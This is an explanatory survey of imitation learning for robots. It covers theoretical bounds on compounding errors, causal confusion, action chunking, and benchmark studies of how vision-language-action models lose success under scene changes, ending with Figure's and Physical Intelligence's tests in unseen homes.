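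Bagnell also reports a real machine, trained with DAgger, that flew between trees in dense forest almost as well as under a human pilot.

The drawback is that the expert has to label situations the machine created. For a car, these may include the moments before a crash, and it may be impossible to put a human driver in them safely.

### When plain imitation is enough

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in 2024 that plain imitation can sometimes do as well on longer tasks as on shorter ones. They analyse policies trained with log-loss, a score that gets worse when the policy gives a low probability to the action the expert took. They assume that the total penalty a run can incur stays within a fixed limit however many steps it has, that the recordings are sufficient to learn a policy from the chosen class, and that the same policy acts at every step. A longer task offers more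 chances to make a mistake, but each recording of it also contains more steps to learn from, and the two effects can cancel out.

The bound is much lower when the total cost of a run is limited. Suppose a run of the 100-step task has a cost of 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake in one run in ten can then add at most 0.1 to the average cost. The quadratic bound was 10 because it allowed a single run to have a cost of 100.

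All these results treat an action as either right or wrong, which suits a chess move or a word but not a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a policy can learn a smooth curve to within a tiny average error and still almost never match it exactly. If 4.001 degrees counts as a mistake when the expert chose 4 degrees, *ε* is 1 and the bound is useless. The theory therefore has to describe how a small error grows or shrinks from step to step.

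### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Engineers call a system stable if the effects of a disturbance die away. If a disturbance shrinks by 10 percent per step, for example, about a third of it remains after ten steps. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that stability does not guarantee safe imitation. They constructed tasks in which the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control, and the training error is small. An imitating policy's error in use can still grow in proportion to 1.05<sup>*T*</sup>, where *T* is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. That is a factor of about 130 over 100 steps and 17,000 over 200. The result applies to policies that are smooth, have no memory, and are either deterministic or add the same kind of random noise everywhere.

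They illustrate the reason with a one-dimensional example. Let *x*<sub>*t*</sub> be how far a machine is from its path and *u*<sub>*t*</sub> the correction it applies:

*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *ξρx*<sub>*t*</sub> + *u*<sub>*t*</sub>,

where *ρ* is a little over 1 and *ξ* is either +1 or −1. The expert knows which, but its recordings stay exactly on the path, at *x* = 0, so they do not reveal the sign. Close to the path, any smooth policy acts roughly like *u* = *kx* for some number *k*. The error is then multiplied at each step by *k* + *ρ* if the sign is positive and by *k* − *ρ* if it is negative. Whatever *k* is, at least one of these is larger than 1 in size, so the error grows in one of the two cases. The full proof uses more dimensions, so that both versions of the system can be stable on their own.

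A policy whose actions depend on the time step can avoid this error growth. It applies −*ρx* at one step and +*ρx* at the next, and one of the two cancels the error completely, whichever sign is correct.

In simulations of the difficult system, longer training lowered the policy's error on recordings left out of training but raised its error when it controlled the system. Purely random actions did better than every learned policy because the system's stability kept their effects from building up.

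If the system is not stable on its own, the error can double at every step in the worst case, and no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can prevent it. But different recordings can fix the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain imitation works even on such systems if the expert's trajectories are spread out enough around the usual path.

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) propose a practical way to make demonstrations cover a wider range of situations. The machine adds a small random disturbance to each expert command as it carries it out, but the recording keeps the command the expert intended. The policy therefore learns how the expert corrects small deviations. Some recordings have to stay undisturbed, or the policy will learn a slightly shifted path.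 Unlike DAgger, this method needs only one round of recording. On a simulated running robot, it did about as well as more elaborate methods that repeatedly consult the expert.

Many VLAs round each movement to one of a fixed set of values and predict those values much as a language model predicts words. The rounding error can grow exponentially in the worst case. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) proved that the effect of this error grows only polynomially, as *T* or *T*<sup>2</sup>, if the system is stable and the policy meets a probabilistic smoothness condition.

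These theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions:

| Result | Main assumptions | Growth of extra cost with task length *T* |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Actions are right or wrong; one mistake can spoil all later steps | Up to *T*<sup>2</sup> |
| Ross and colleagues, DAgger | The expert labels the policy's own situations and can recover quickly from a mistake | Roughly *T* |
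| Foster, Block and Misra | The policy can learn the expert's exact actions; the total cost of a run has a fixed limit | None |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions; simple policies; recordings close to one path | Exponential in the worst case |
| Cao and Xie | Rounded actions; stable system; smooth policy | Polynomial |

Errors can grow exponentially, but most robot arms have some protection against this. Their policies usually output a target position, and a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards it. Zhang and colleagues point out that the arm and controller together form a stable system for the policy to act on. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) relates how much the controller amplifies imitation errors to its settings, including how stiffly it pulls the arm.

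### Learning the wrong cause

Bagnell's flying robot would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding another one. He suggested giving control policies like the robot's a memory, but extra information can make a policy learned by imitation worse.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain this with a car whose camera can see the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings the light is an excellent predictor of braking, so the policy can learn to brake when the light is on instead of when a pedestrian steps out. It matches the recordings almost perfectly. On the road, the light never comes on because the policy never brakes. A policy trained with the dashboard hidden has to use the pedestrian, and drives well.

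The previous action can mislead a policy in the same way. Suppose a recording with ten frames a second shows a car waiting 30 seconds at a red light. A policy that repeats the last action is right on 299 of the 300 frames and wrong only on the one where the driver pulls away. If that policy drives the car and repeats its own last action, it will never leave a stop. Researchers call the general fault the copycat problem, and they call the case where the car stays stopped the inertia problem.

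de Haan and colleagues reproduce results by Wang and others from a simulated city in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two driving policies had identical architectures, but only one received the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error score on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Average distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Average interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
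| Average collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied widely between runs, but the policy that did worse on the recordings did better on every driving measure. An open-loop test, which compares a policy's outputs with a recording, therefore cannot reliably detect the fault. A closed-loop test can, because the policy's outputs change what happens next.

De Haan and colleagues propose finding out which inputs cause the expert's actions. They train a network with randomly chosen inputs hidden, so that it contains a policy for every possible set of causes. The expert then labels the situations in which these policies disagree most, which took far fewer queries than DAgger. If no expert is available, the machine tries the policies out and compares their rewards. However, as *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out, the researchers tested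 this on simple games and simulated tasks to which they had deliberately added a misleading input. That paper describes a narrower method that targets only the previous action and needs no trial runs during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary the machine's starting position to identify which inputs to hide, but they tested this only on two simple control systems.

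Researchers disagree about whether this is a separate problem or a result of distribution shift caused by feedback. The second view has some merit, because relying on the dashboard light would do no harm if the expert kept driving. The policy's mistake about causes does harm only once its own actions break the link between the light and the pedestrian. DAgger can help in either case, since its new examples include pedestrians with no brake light. But the distinction matters for anyone who can't keep asking an expert, because more recordings of the same kind will preserve the misleading link.

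*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the problem as unsolved under either name. Each version has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one version works on another. The paper's examples include vision-language-action models (VLAs) whose actions are tied to the camera's viewpoint and change little when the wording of the instruction changes.

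### Committing to a block of actions

Many robot policies now predict a block of future actions and carry out several of them before using a new observation, a method called action chunking. A robot that sends 50 commands a second and executes 25 at a time acts on a new camera image only twice a second. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) notes that action chunking is largely unique to imitation learning. Controllers trained with reinforcement learning generally work best when they react as fast as possible.

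Zhang and colleagues proved one reason why executing actions in blocks helps. In the examples where errors grow exponentially, the damage comes from the policy reacting to its own errors at every step. During a block the policy does not react, and if the system is stable on its own, earlier errors fade. With long enough blocks, the error in use is at most a constant times the training error, however long the task. The blocks can be quite short, but the robot has to execute them in full. Predicting a block and then replanning after its first action does not give the same guarantee. In a difficult simulated task, hanging up a tool, executing slightly longer blocks greatly increased the success rate, even though the policy had complete information about the scene.

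Action chunking, in which a policy chooses a block of actions at a time, does not protect against growing errors on a system that is unstable without constant correction. There are also other explanations for its success. One is that human experts do not act only on what they currently see. They may pause or follow a plan that no single image shows, and a block can capture some of that. Another popular explanation is that the actions within a block fit together because the policy chooses them jointly. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) tested this by choosing each action in the block separately, and found that performance on the simulated tasks did not depend on joint choice. Policies that chose each action from an older observation also needed fewer examples to learn than policies that used only the current one.

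In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added a small error to one action and measured whether its effect grew or shrank, both when the robot finished its block of actions and when the policy replanned. Errors did not shrink consistently in either case, so fading errors cannot fully explain why blocks work.

Committing to a block of actions slows the robot's reactions. If someone moves a cup just after the robot has committed to a half-second block, the gripper will close where the cup used to be. A car moving at 15 metres per second covers 7.5 metres in that time, which could be most of the distance to a pedestrian. Shorter blocks reduce the delay, but successive blocks may then conflict and make the motion jerky. If one block steers left of an obstacle and the next steers right, the robot may hit it.

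Several methods aim to produce smooth motion without long blocks. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) describes real-time chunking, which treats the actions the robot is about to execute as fixed and fills in the rest of the new block to match. The method in *Adaptive Mean Flow for Responsive Closed-Loop Robot Control* (2026) replans quickly and starts each prediction from the previous one. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* argues that tying new actions to old ones still makes a robot slower to react, so such methods partly replace the delay from long blocks with another.

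Observing and replanning more often also helps only if the policy can recover from errors. In Goyal's measurements, replanning rarely made a growing error clearly shrink. He recommends training policies explicitly on the deviations they will have to correct, because ordinary imitation does not reliably teach this.

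## How much do robot models lose when a familiar test is changed?

Most researchers who build vision-language-action models (VLAs) report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. The test is closed-loop, so compounding errors lower the score. The best models now complete nearly all of the tasks, and the model in *GeoMem-VLA* (2026) averages 98.9 percent success. Since 2025, several groups have altered LIBERO's scenes and tested such models on the new versions. Some changes lower the success rate by a few percentage points, while others reduce it to nearly zero.

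### What a score of 98 percent measures

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark designed to study whether a robot that learns tasks one after another can build on old skills without losing them. Each of its 130 tasks has a written instruction, a simulated scene and a goal that software can check, such as the bowl being on the plate. People steered the simulated arm to record 50 example trajectories per task.

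VLA researchers mostly use 40 of the tasks, in four suites of ten. In the Spatial suite, the robot has to use location to tell which of two identical bowls to pick up. In the Object suite, it picks up a different item in each task. The Goal suite keeps the same objects in the same places and changes only what the robot should do with them. The Long suite has longer tasks.

A model usually trains on example trajectories for these tasks and then attempts each task 50 times. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the test keeps the instruction, objects, background and goal from training and changes only the objects' starting positions, by amounts a viewer can hardly see.

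The usual score, or nominal success rate, therefore measures how reliably a policy repeats a known task in a known scene. Doing so reliably is a real achievement because small errors can grow, but a high score is almost no evidence that the policy will work in other scenes. The score also no longer separates the best models. *GeoMem-VLA* scores 0.4 points higher than the next listed model, a difference of 8 runs in 2,000.

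### Missing objects and nonsense instructions

One LIBERO instruction is to put the salad dressing in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the gripper closed where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the robot still reached for the dressing with almost the same movement.

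When an object was moved, the arm kept reaching for its old place. Two widely used VLAs, OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0, failed completely once the object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual position. A later model, π0.5, still succeeded some of the time at distances up to about 0.4 units.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that high LIBERO scores largely reflect rote memorisation. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), by much of the same team, repeats the three observations but cautions that they "do not by themselves establish memorization". Its results support the caution. A robot that replayed stored movements would miss any object that had moved, yet π0.5 succeeded about 73 percent of the time on average when the target was moved before the run. OpenVLA succeeded only about 9 percent of the time, which is consistent with replay.

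Shortcut learning is a better explanation. A policy trained by imitation can rely on any cue that predicts the right action in its training data. If the arrangement of a scene reveals the task, the policy can act without using the instruction, much as the car in de Haan and colleagues' example could brake based on the brake light instead of the pedestrian.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model called OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, and its success on the Object suite hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero because the robot tended to fetch the original one. They report a large loss from blank instructions only on the Long suite. This is puzzling because only the instruction distinguishes the ten tasks in the Goal suite.

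Newer models still have the problem, though less severely. In *Beyond Appearance Shifts*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) found that π0.5 succeeded in 197 of 200 runs on its usual Object tasks but only 68 of 200 when they swapped the target object.

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces such shortcuts to how researchers assemble training data, from collections that each vary little internally but differ greatly from one another. If every recording from one laboratory shows a blue table and the same task, a model can predict the task from the table alone. The instruction can also become a shortcut. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes VLAs in which a familiar instruction overrides what the camera shows.

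### Cameras, starting positions and other changes

LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 altered tasks. The changes affect the camera, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background, image noise, or the layout of objects. In their first analysis, Fei and colleagues tested ten models and found that performance fell most when they moved the camera or changed the arm's starting position.

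| Success rate (%) | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera moved | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Arm starts elsewhere | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Instruction reworded | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 |

The small loss from new wording may not be a good sign, because a policy that ignores its instructions would score the same however they were worded. The results for lighting depend partly on a second camera on the robot's wrist, which has a close and fairly stable view of the object. The standard version of OpenVLA-OFT lost 11 points under altered lighting, while a version without the wrist camera lost 27. That version's success rate fell to 16.8 percent when the outside camera moved.

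Scores have improved considerably since then. In October 2025, the best model without special training succeeded in 69.6 percent of all LIBERO-Plus tasks. A year later, *RoboSeed* (2026) reported 80.0 percent for a model trained only on ordinary LIBERO, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 87.8 percent. The ΔWAM model also succeeded in 96.2 percent of tasks in which the arm started in a different position, where every model in the first analysis had scored about 50 percent or less. Its overall score was still about ten points below its nominal rate of 98.2 percent, and *ΔWAM* reports that the model does not solve changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of objects.

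### Changes before and during a run

LIBERO-Plus makes all its changes before the robot starts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, from October 2026, has 22 changes of this kind and adds 20 that happen during a run. The target may move as the gripper approaches it, an obstacle may appear in the arm's path, or the object may leave the gripper and land elsewhere on the table. The researchers reviewed every altered task six times to check that it was still possible.

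The researchers tested 17 policies on eight tasks, two from each suite. They call these tasks "held out" because they left them out of a new set of altered training examples, but the policies may still have learned the ordinary versions.

On the unchanged test, the policies' success rates ranged from 63.8 to 98.5 percent. Their average success rates ranged from 33.9 to 71.2 percent with changes made before the run, and from 35.3 to 81.8 percent with changes made during it. Every policy lost at least 16 percentage points in each setting. The table shows seven of the policies.

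| Policy | Unaltered (%) | Changed before the run (%) | Changed during the run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| OpenVLA | 64.6 | 33.9 | 36.4 |
| π0 | 63.8 | 38.6 | 35.3 |

FastWAM beat π0.5 by 4.5 points on the unaltered tasks but did worse under both kinds of change, so choosing between them by their unaltered-task scores would have favored the less robust model. FastWAM did worse partly because it almost never succeeded with degraded camera images in three of the four suites, while π0.5 was largely unaffected by them.

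π0's nominal rate is about 30 points lower here than in LIBERO-Plus, so absolute scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. The losses also varied enormously with the kind of change. The next table gives the lowest and highest average among the 17 policies.

| What changes | Before the run (%) | During the run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, shapes and paths of the task's objects | 25.0–63.8 | 20.6–77.3 |
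| Surroundings, clutter and appearance | 37.6–89.3 | 41.9–84.7 |
| Camera images and other inputs | 5.2–70.8 | 41.3–93.6 |
| Timing and execution of actions | 0.0–86.7 | 30.8–96.8 |
| The robot's own position or grip | 19.2–98.3 | 7.2–79.0 |
| Wording of the instruction | 46.3–97.1 | 61.3–96.7 |

The timing row covers only one change made before the run, such as a fixed delay or a different control rate. Fifteen of the 17 policies succeeded 5 percent of the time or less with this change, while X-VLA reached 71.7 percent and LingBot-VA 86.7 percent. Delays are ordinary faults in real machines, so the timing result matters more than its small share of the average suggests.

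The timing of the change also mattered. LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7 percent of the time when the object's destination moved before the run, but only 29.2 percent when it moved during the run. The pattern reversed for the camera, with 6.3 percent success when it moved before the run and 60.8 percent when it moved during the run. This may be because a policy whose camera moves partway through has already done some of the task with a familiar view.

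These averages don't show how often a robot would fail in a real kitchen, because the benchmark's designers chose how strong to make each change. The averages also give a rare camera fault about as much weight as a moved bowl.

### The frozen-camera experiment

A policy can only cope with a moved object if it uses the images that arrive after the move. To test this, the researchers froze the images of five policies just before each change made during a run. The freeze lasted one-eighth as long as a normal run. They compared success with live and frozen images, and repeated the comparison without any change to the scene. They defined the gain from live images as

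*G* = (*S*<sub>changed, live</sub> − *S*<sub>changed, frozen</sub>) − (*S*<sub>normal, live</sub> − *S*<sub>normal, frozen</sub>),

where each *S* is a success rate.

The average gain was negative for all five policies, from −4.1 points for π0.5 to −19.8 for OpenVLA-OFT. A negative gain means that live images helped less after a change than in a normal run, though they may still have helped. When the target moved, for example, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 5.4 percent of the time with live images and never with frozen ones. In normal runs the rates were 97.1 and 45.6 percent, a difference of 51.5 points, so the gain was 5.4 − 51.5 = −46.1 points. A policy that nearly always fails after a change can't do much worse with frozen images, so its gain will tend to be negative.

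When the object π0.5 was carrying ended up elsewhere on the table, the policy succeeded 65.3 percent of the time with live images and 19.4 percent with frozen ones, so it clearly used what it saw. When an obstacle appeared in its path, it succeeded more often with frozen images (41.3 percent) than with live ones (21.1 percent). Another policy, Cosmos Policy, succeeded 50.0 percent of the time with frozen images and 9.0 percent with live ones. Seeing the obstacle apparently disrupted these policies more than the obstacle itself did.

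Using new images more often did not reliably improve success. The researchers varied how much of each planned block of actions the policies carried out before using a new image. Under five of the changes, success averaged 21.6 percent when the policies carried out the whole block, 24.1 percent with half and 19.2 percent with an eighth.

Pausing the robot after a change raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies. But with the pause, each policy succeeded at nearly the same rate whatever the change was, even when the target had moved. The pause may therefore have prevented or outlasted some changes instead of helping the robot deal with them.

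### Several changes at once

A robot in use may encounter a new container, a new colour and poor light on the same day. In LIBERO-Pro2.0, some combinations of changes lowered success rates only slightly further. When the object colour, table texture and lighting all changed, the five policies still succeeded 75 to 87 percent of the time.

Other combinations of changes lowered success far more than either change did alone. The five policies succeeded 70 to 88 percent of the time when the researchers changed the size and position of an opening, and 87 to 99 percent when they changed an object's colour. With both changes together, the policies succeeded 9 to 13 percent of the time. If the two changes had caused failures independently, π0.5 would have succeeded about 65 percent of the time (0.700 × 0.925), but its success rate was 12.5 percent.

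That figure needs some caution because all five policies scored close to 12.5 percent, the score a policy would get by always completing one of the eight tasks and failing the other seven. Such similar scores suggest that the same obstacle in particular scenes affected all five policies, rather than each having a separate weakness.

Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times for each pair of changes, and it consistently did worse than it would have if the two changes had acted independently. Testing one change at a time therefore tends to overestimate how well a policy will handle several at once.

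### Does training on altered scenes help?

LIBERO-Pro2.0 tested whether robustness carries over to other tasks by further training π0.5 on 800 example trajectories from altered scenes and 800 from ordinary ones. The altered examples covered five kinds of change, each made both before and during runs. On the eight held-out tasks, average success under these changes rose from 47.9 to 70.1 percent.

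| Change | Before extra training (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Target moved | 61.9 | 68.8 |
| Destination moved | 71.0 | 73.2 |
| Obstacle in the path | 19.8 | 96.3 |
| Camera misaligned | 8.1 | 20.8 |
| Robot's position changed | 78.7 | 91.7 |

Most of the improvement came from obstacles, while the average gain on the other four changes was about 9 points. The eight "held out" test tasks were not entirely new to the model, because the ordinary examples covered all 40 LIBERO tasks. The experiment shows that π0.5 could learn to avoid an obstacle in some tasks and do the same in other tasks it already knew. The experiment did not test whether the training helped with a new kind of change.

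Training a robot model on altered scenes may not prepare it for a different set of changes. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, which raised its score on the LIBERO-Plus test from 67.9 to 79.5 percent. Its success rate with the camera moved rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent. But when the LIBERO-Pro2.0 team tested a version trained on this data under changes made before a run, it averaged 59.2 percent, compared with 59.3 percent for the version without the extra training. The version with the extra training succeeded only about 10 percent of the time under LIBERO-Pro2.0's camera changes.

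LIBERO-Plus moves only the outside camera, while LIBERO-Pro2.0 can also misalign the cameras with each other. Training on one set of camera changes evidently did not make the model robust to camera changes in general.

### Comparing matched runs

An average can stay the same while the outcomes of individual runs change. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, therefore ran each simulated household task in matched pairs. The two runs in each pair had the same starting arrangement and random choices in the policy, and differed only in the change being tested.

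Researchers tested NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 on four tasks: soaking a pan, rinsing a sink, stacking bowls in a cabinet and washing lettuce. These were the only ones of 16 candidates that the model completed in at least 12 of 20 unaltered runs. Its average success rate on the four without alterations was 73.8 percent.

Blurring the camera images reduced the success rate to 55.0, 22.5 and 0 percent as the blur got stronger. At the strongest setting, every run that had succeeded without blur failed before completing the first step of the task. Dimming the lights had almost no effect on the average success rate.

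Across the 80 pairs, turning the outside camera by up to 2 degrees changed four successes into failures and four failures into successes, so the average stayed the same. This suggests that some runs were so close to failing or succeeding that a tiny difference in the image could decide them. Turning the camera by up to 6 degrees lowered the average by 18.8 points, while turning it by up to 10 degrees lowered it by 13.8, so larger changes do not always cause larger losses.

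Wang and colleagues do not claim that these patterns hold for other models. They tried two others, but these completed only one and two of 40 unaltered runs, too few for a comparison.

### Do simulated tests mislead?

The results above all come from simulators, so they may not predict how the models would perform on real robots. In OpenAI's experiments with a robot hand, a policy with a higher simulated score did far worse on the real hand. Differences between simulation and reality cannot explain the losses on LIBERO, because the models were trained and tested in the same simulator. But a model trained on more varied, real recordings might lose less when something changes in a real room.

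In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) compared simulated and real tests directly. They built a digital version of their laboratory and used system identification to make the simulated arm move much like the real one. They then ran three VLAs, all trained on real recordings, in both the simulated and the real laboratory. The nearly 800 pairs of runs covered seven tasks and five changes to the images, objects or required movements.

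They scored each run by the share of the task's stages that the robot completed, such as reaching, grasping and lifting. The simulated and real scores were strongly correlated, both overall and under each separate change (p < 0.001 in every case). The two sets of scores were also close to equal, and the models ranked in mostly the same order in simulation and reality.

This is good evidence that a carefully matched simulator can measure how much a change affects a real robot. However, the evidence covers only one type of arm in one laboratory, and the real runs did not include altered instructions. Because the scores include partial credit, they are also a less clear measure of how often the robot finishes the job. The result does not validate LIBERO, whose simulator was not adjusted in this way to match a particular real robot.

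Sedlacek and colleagues then used their simulator for a larger test with 15 changes and about 4,000 runs per model. Unfamiliar objects had the greatest effect. Moved objects had the second greatest, lowering the scores of π0 and a related model, π0-FAST, by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Instructions that required general knowledge also caused large losses, especially for π0, so the wording did affect these models' performance.

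Sedlacek and colleagues found that blur and contrast had the least effect, whereas blur was the most damaging change in RoboCasa-Shift. The two studies used different models and blur strengths, and Sedlacek and colleagues suggest that the varied images in their training data may have helped their models. Moving objects had a more consistent effect, causing substantial losses in LIBERO-PRO, LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Pro2.0, and in REALM, where the models had learned from real recordings.

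## How well do robots work in homes and workplaces they have not seen?

On September 17, 2026, Figure published results from tests of its humanoid robots in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that the robots had never entered. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and they completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent. A version of the model without the same early training completed 35. Figure's founder posted four hours of video from the homes (Adcock, 2026).

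A new home is a harder test than an altered simulation because the furniture, floor, lighting and objects all change at once. Testing in unfamiliar homes was also new for Figure, whose previous model, Helix 02, worked in the places where the company had recorded its training data. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain noted that Figure had not yet shown its dishwasher robot working in a second kitchen.

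### Figure's test in 30 homes

The new model, Helix 2.5, first learned from Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Figure is spending a billion dollars over a year to pay people to film themselves doing chores. The engineers then trained three policies from this model, one for each chore, using recordings made in other places.

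Figure calls the result "zero-shot", meaning that the robots had no specific training on the homes or the objects. They had practised the chores, but Figure recorded nothing in the 30 homes and did not adjust the policies between them. It also kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the recordings for each chore. Park (2026) explains in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* that an AI model searched those recordings for overlaps and people then checked its results. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces were already in each home.

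Before each trial, staff scattered the toys, dropped the towels without arranging them or messed up the bed. The table gives the rules and the counts that Park copied from Figure's chart.

| Chore | Required for success | Time limit | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet in place, duvet flat | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
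| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |

Robots got no partial credit, so one that put away 14 of 15 toys failed. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure. Scoring only whole chores is stricter than giving partial credit, as Sedlacek and colleagues did in their tests, and closer to what a household would care about.

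Counting a chore as a success only if the robot handles every item also makes long chores look worse. If the robot had the same independent chance with each item, 40 percent success on 14 toys would mean about 94 percent per toy, and 62 percent on four towels would mean about 89 percent per towel. These estimates are rough because real failures tend to cluster in difficult rooms, but they suggest that toys had the lowest score because there were so many of them.

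Figure gives the success rate without Index as 9 percent in its text, but the counts come to 8.3 percent. The difference is large either way, and Figure designed the comparison well, giving both versions the same architecture, training settings, chore recordings and starting conditions. ifanr's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind and that none of the three chores made up more than 1.9 percent of Index. The early training therefore very likely caused the improvement.

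But the weaker version is easy to beat because it started from random numbers, whereas Helix 02 started from a vision-language model (VLM). The test shows that learning from human behaviour is much better than no early training, but not how it compares with starting from a VLM.

According to Tencent Technology's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, Helix 2.5 in unfamiliar homes roughly matched the success rate of a Helix 02 policy that had trained in the place where Figure tested it, and needed half as many recordings of the chore. Since the robot trained on site also failed nearly half the time, unfamiliar rooms can't be the main reason for the failures. These chores are still hard for Figure's robots even in a room they know. The two models differ in other ways, however, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a new home.

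The robots showed some ability to recover from mistakes, which policies trained by imitation often lack. They stepped back when badly placed, changed their stance, and walked around to the far side of a bed to finish making it.

### Does 56 percent count as generalisation?

Two roboticists criticised the result within days, as GeekPark's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports. Tony Zhao, who runs the rival home-robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed to the 183 failures and wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability. Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the robot motion-control company Synapticon, praised Figure for publishing its success rates but thought the rates proved that imitation learning does not generalise, because in his view a system generalises only if it works every time it is put in a new place.

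Ensslen's definition doesn't separate how reliable a robot is from how much worse it performs in a new home. A robot that makes 67 percent of beds in both its training home and a stranger's home performs no worse in the new one, even though nobody would want to rely on it in either. Figure's results look more like this than like a policy whose performance drops sharply outside its training conditions. Zhao's objection is stronger, because an owner whose home has children, pets and breakable things needs to know whether the robot can be left alone.

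Sunday Robotics has reported 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding clothes, or 99.1 percent, compared with Figure's 62 percent for folding four towels. GeekPark warns against comparing the two rates directly, since each of Sunday's attempts covered one garment. But a robot with Sunday's success rate would still fold four garments in a row about 96 percent of the time, so the difference in counting explains only a small part of the gap. The robots and the items also differed.

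Rivière and Denain suggest that a general-purpose robot could find a large consumer market at around $20,000 if it folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90 percent reliability. Figure's robots are well short of that reliability on whole chores. GeekPark's reporter thought the rented homes still looked much like 30 well-lit show homes, so scores might well be lower in an occupied, untidy house.

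Figure expects more data to close the gap. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index, up to eight times the smallest amount, and the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell smoothly as the data increased. Results from the three models trained on less data predicted the fourth model's error very closely. This is useful for planning, but the error is an open-loop measure, and de Haan and colleagues' driving example showed that a policy can match recordings better and still drive worse. Nobody can yet tell from Figure's curve how much data it would take to get from 56 percent to 90. Figure says that it has not solved the problem of general-purpose humanoids.

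### Physical Intelligence's robots in new kitchens and bedrooms

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) argued that the biggest challenge in robotics was performing even simple tasks in a new setting, rather than agility. To prepare for new settings, the company trained its π0.5 model on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in real homes, along with data from other robots, laboratories and the web.

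π0.5 was trained on recordings from around 104 homes, according to Rivière and Denain. In homes it had never seen, it performed nearly as well as a comparison model trained in the test homes. This agrees with Figure's comparison of Helix 2.5 and Helix 02, and suggests that once a model has trained on enough different homes, its performance drops relatively little in a new one. But π0.5 often needed more than one attempt at a task, so it also fell short of the reliability a customer would expect.

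In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues tested a later model of the same name in four unseen kitchens and two unseen bedrooms. Each of the 14 scenarios had three to six instructions, such as to put things away, open furniture or clean up a spill. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and the model in between. The score was the share of individual instructions carried out correctly, so it isn't comparable with Figure's. If errors were independent, a robot that got 90 percent of instructions right would finish a job of five instructions only 59 percent of the time.

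Across their experiments, Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90 percent on tasks that were in the training data. On new tasks, or familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them, the rates were between 60 and 80 percent. These unfamiliar cases were further from the training data than Figure's tests, because Figure's robots had trained on all three chores.

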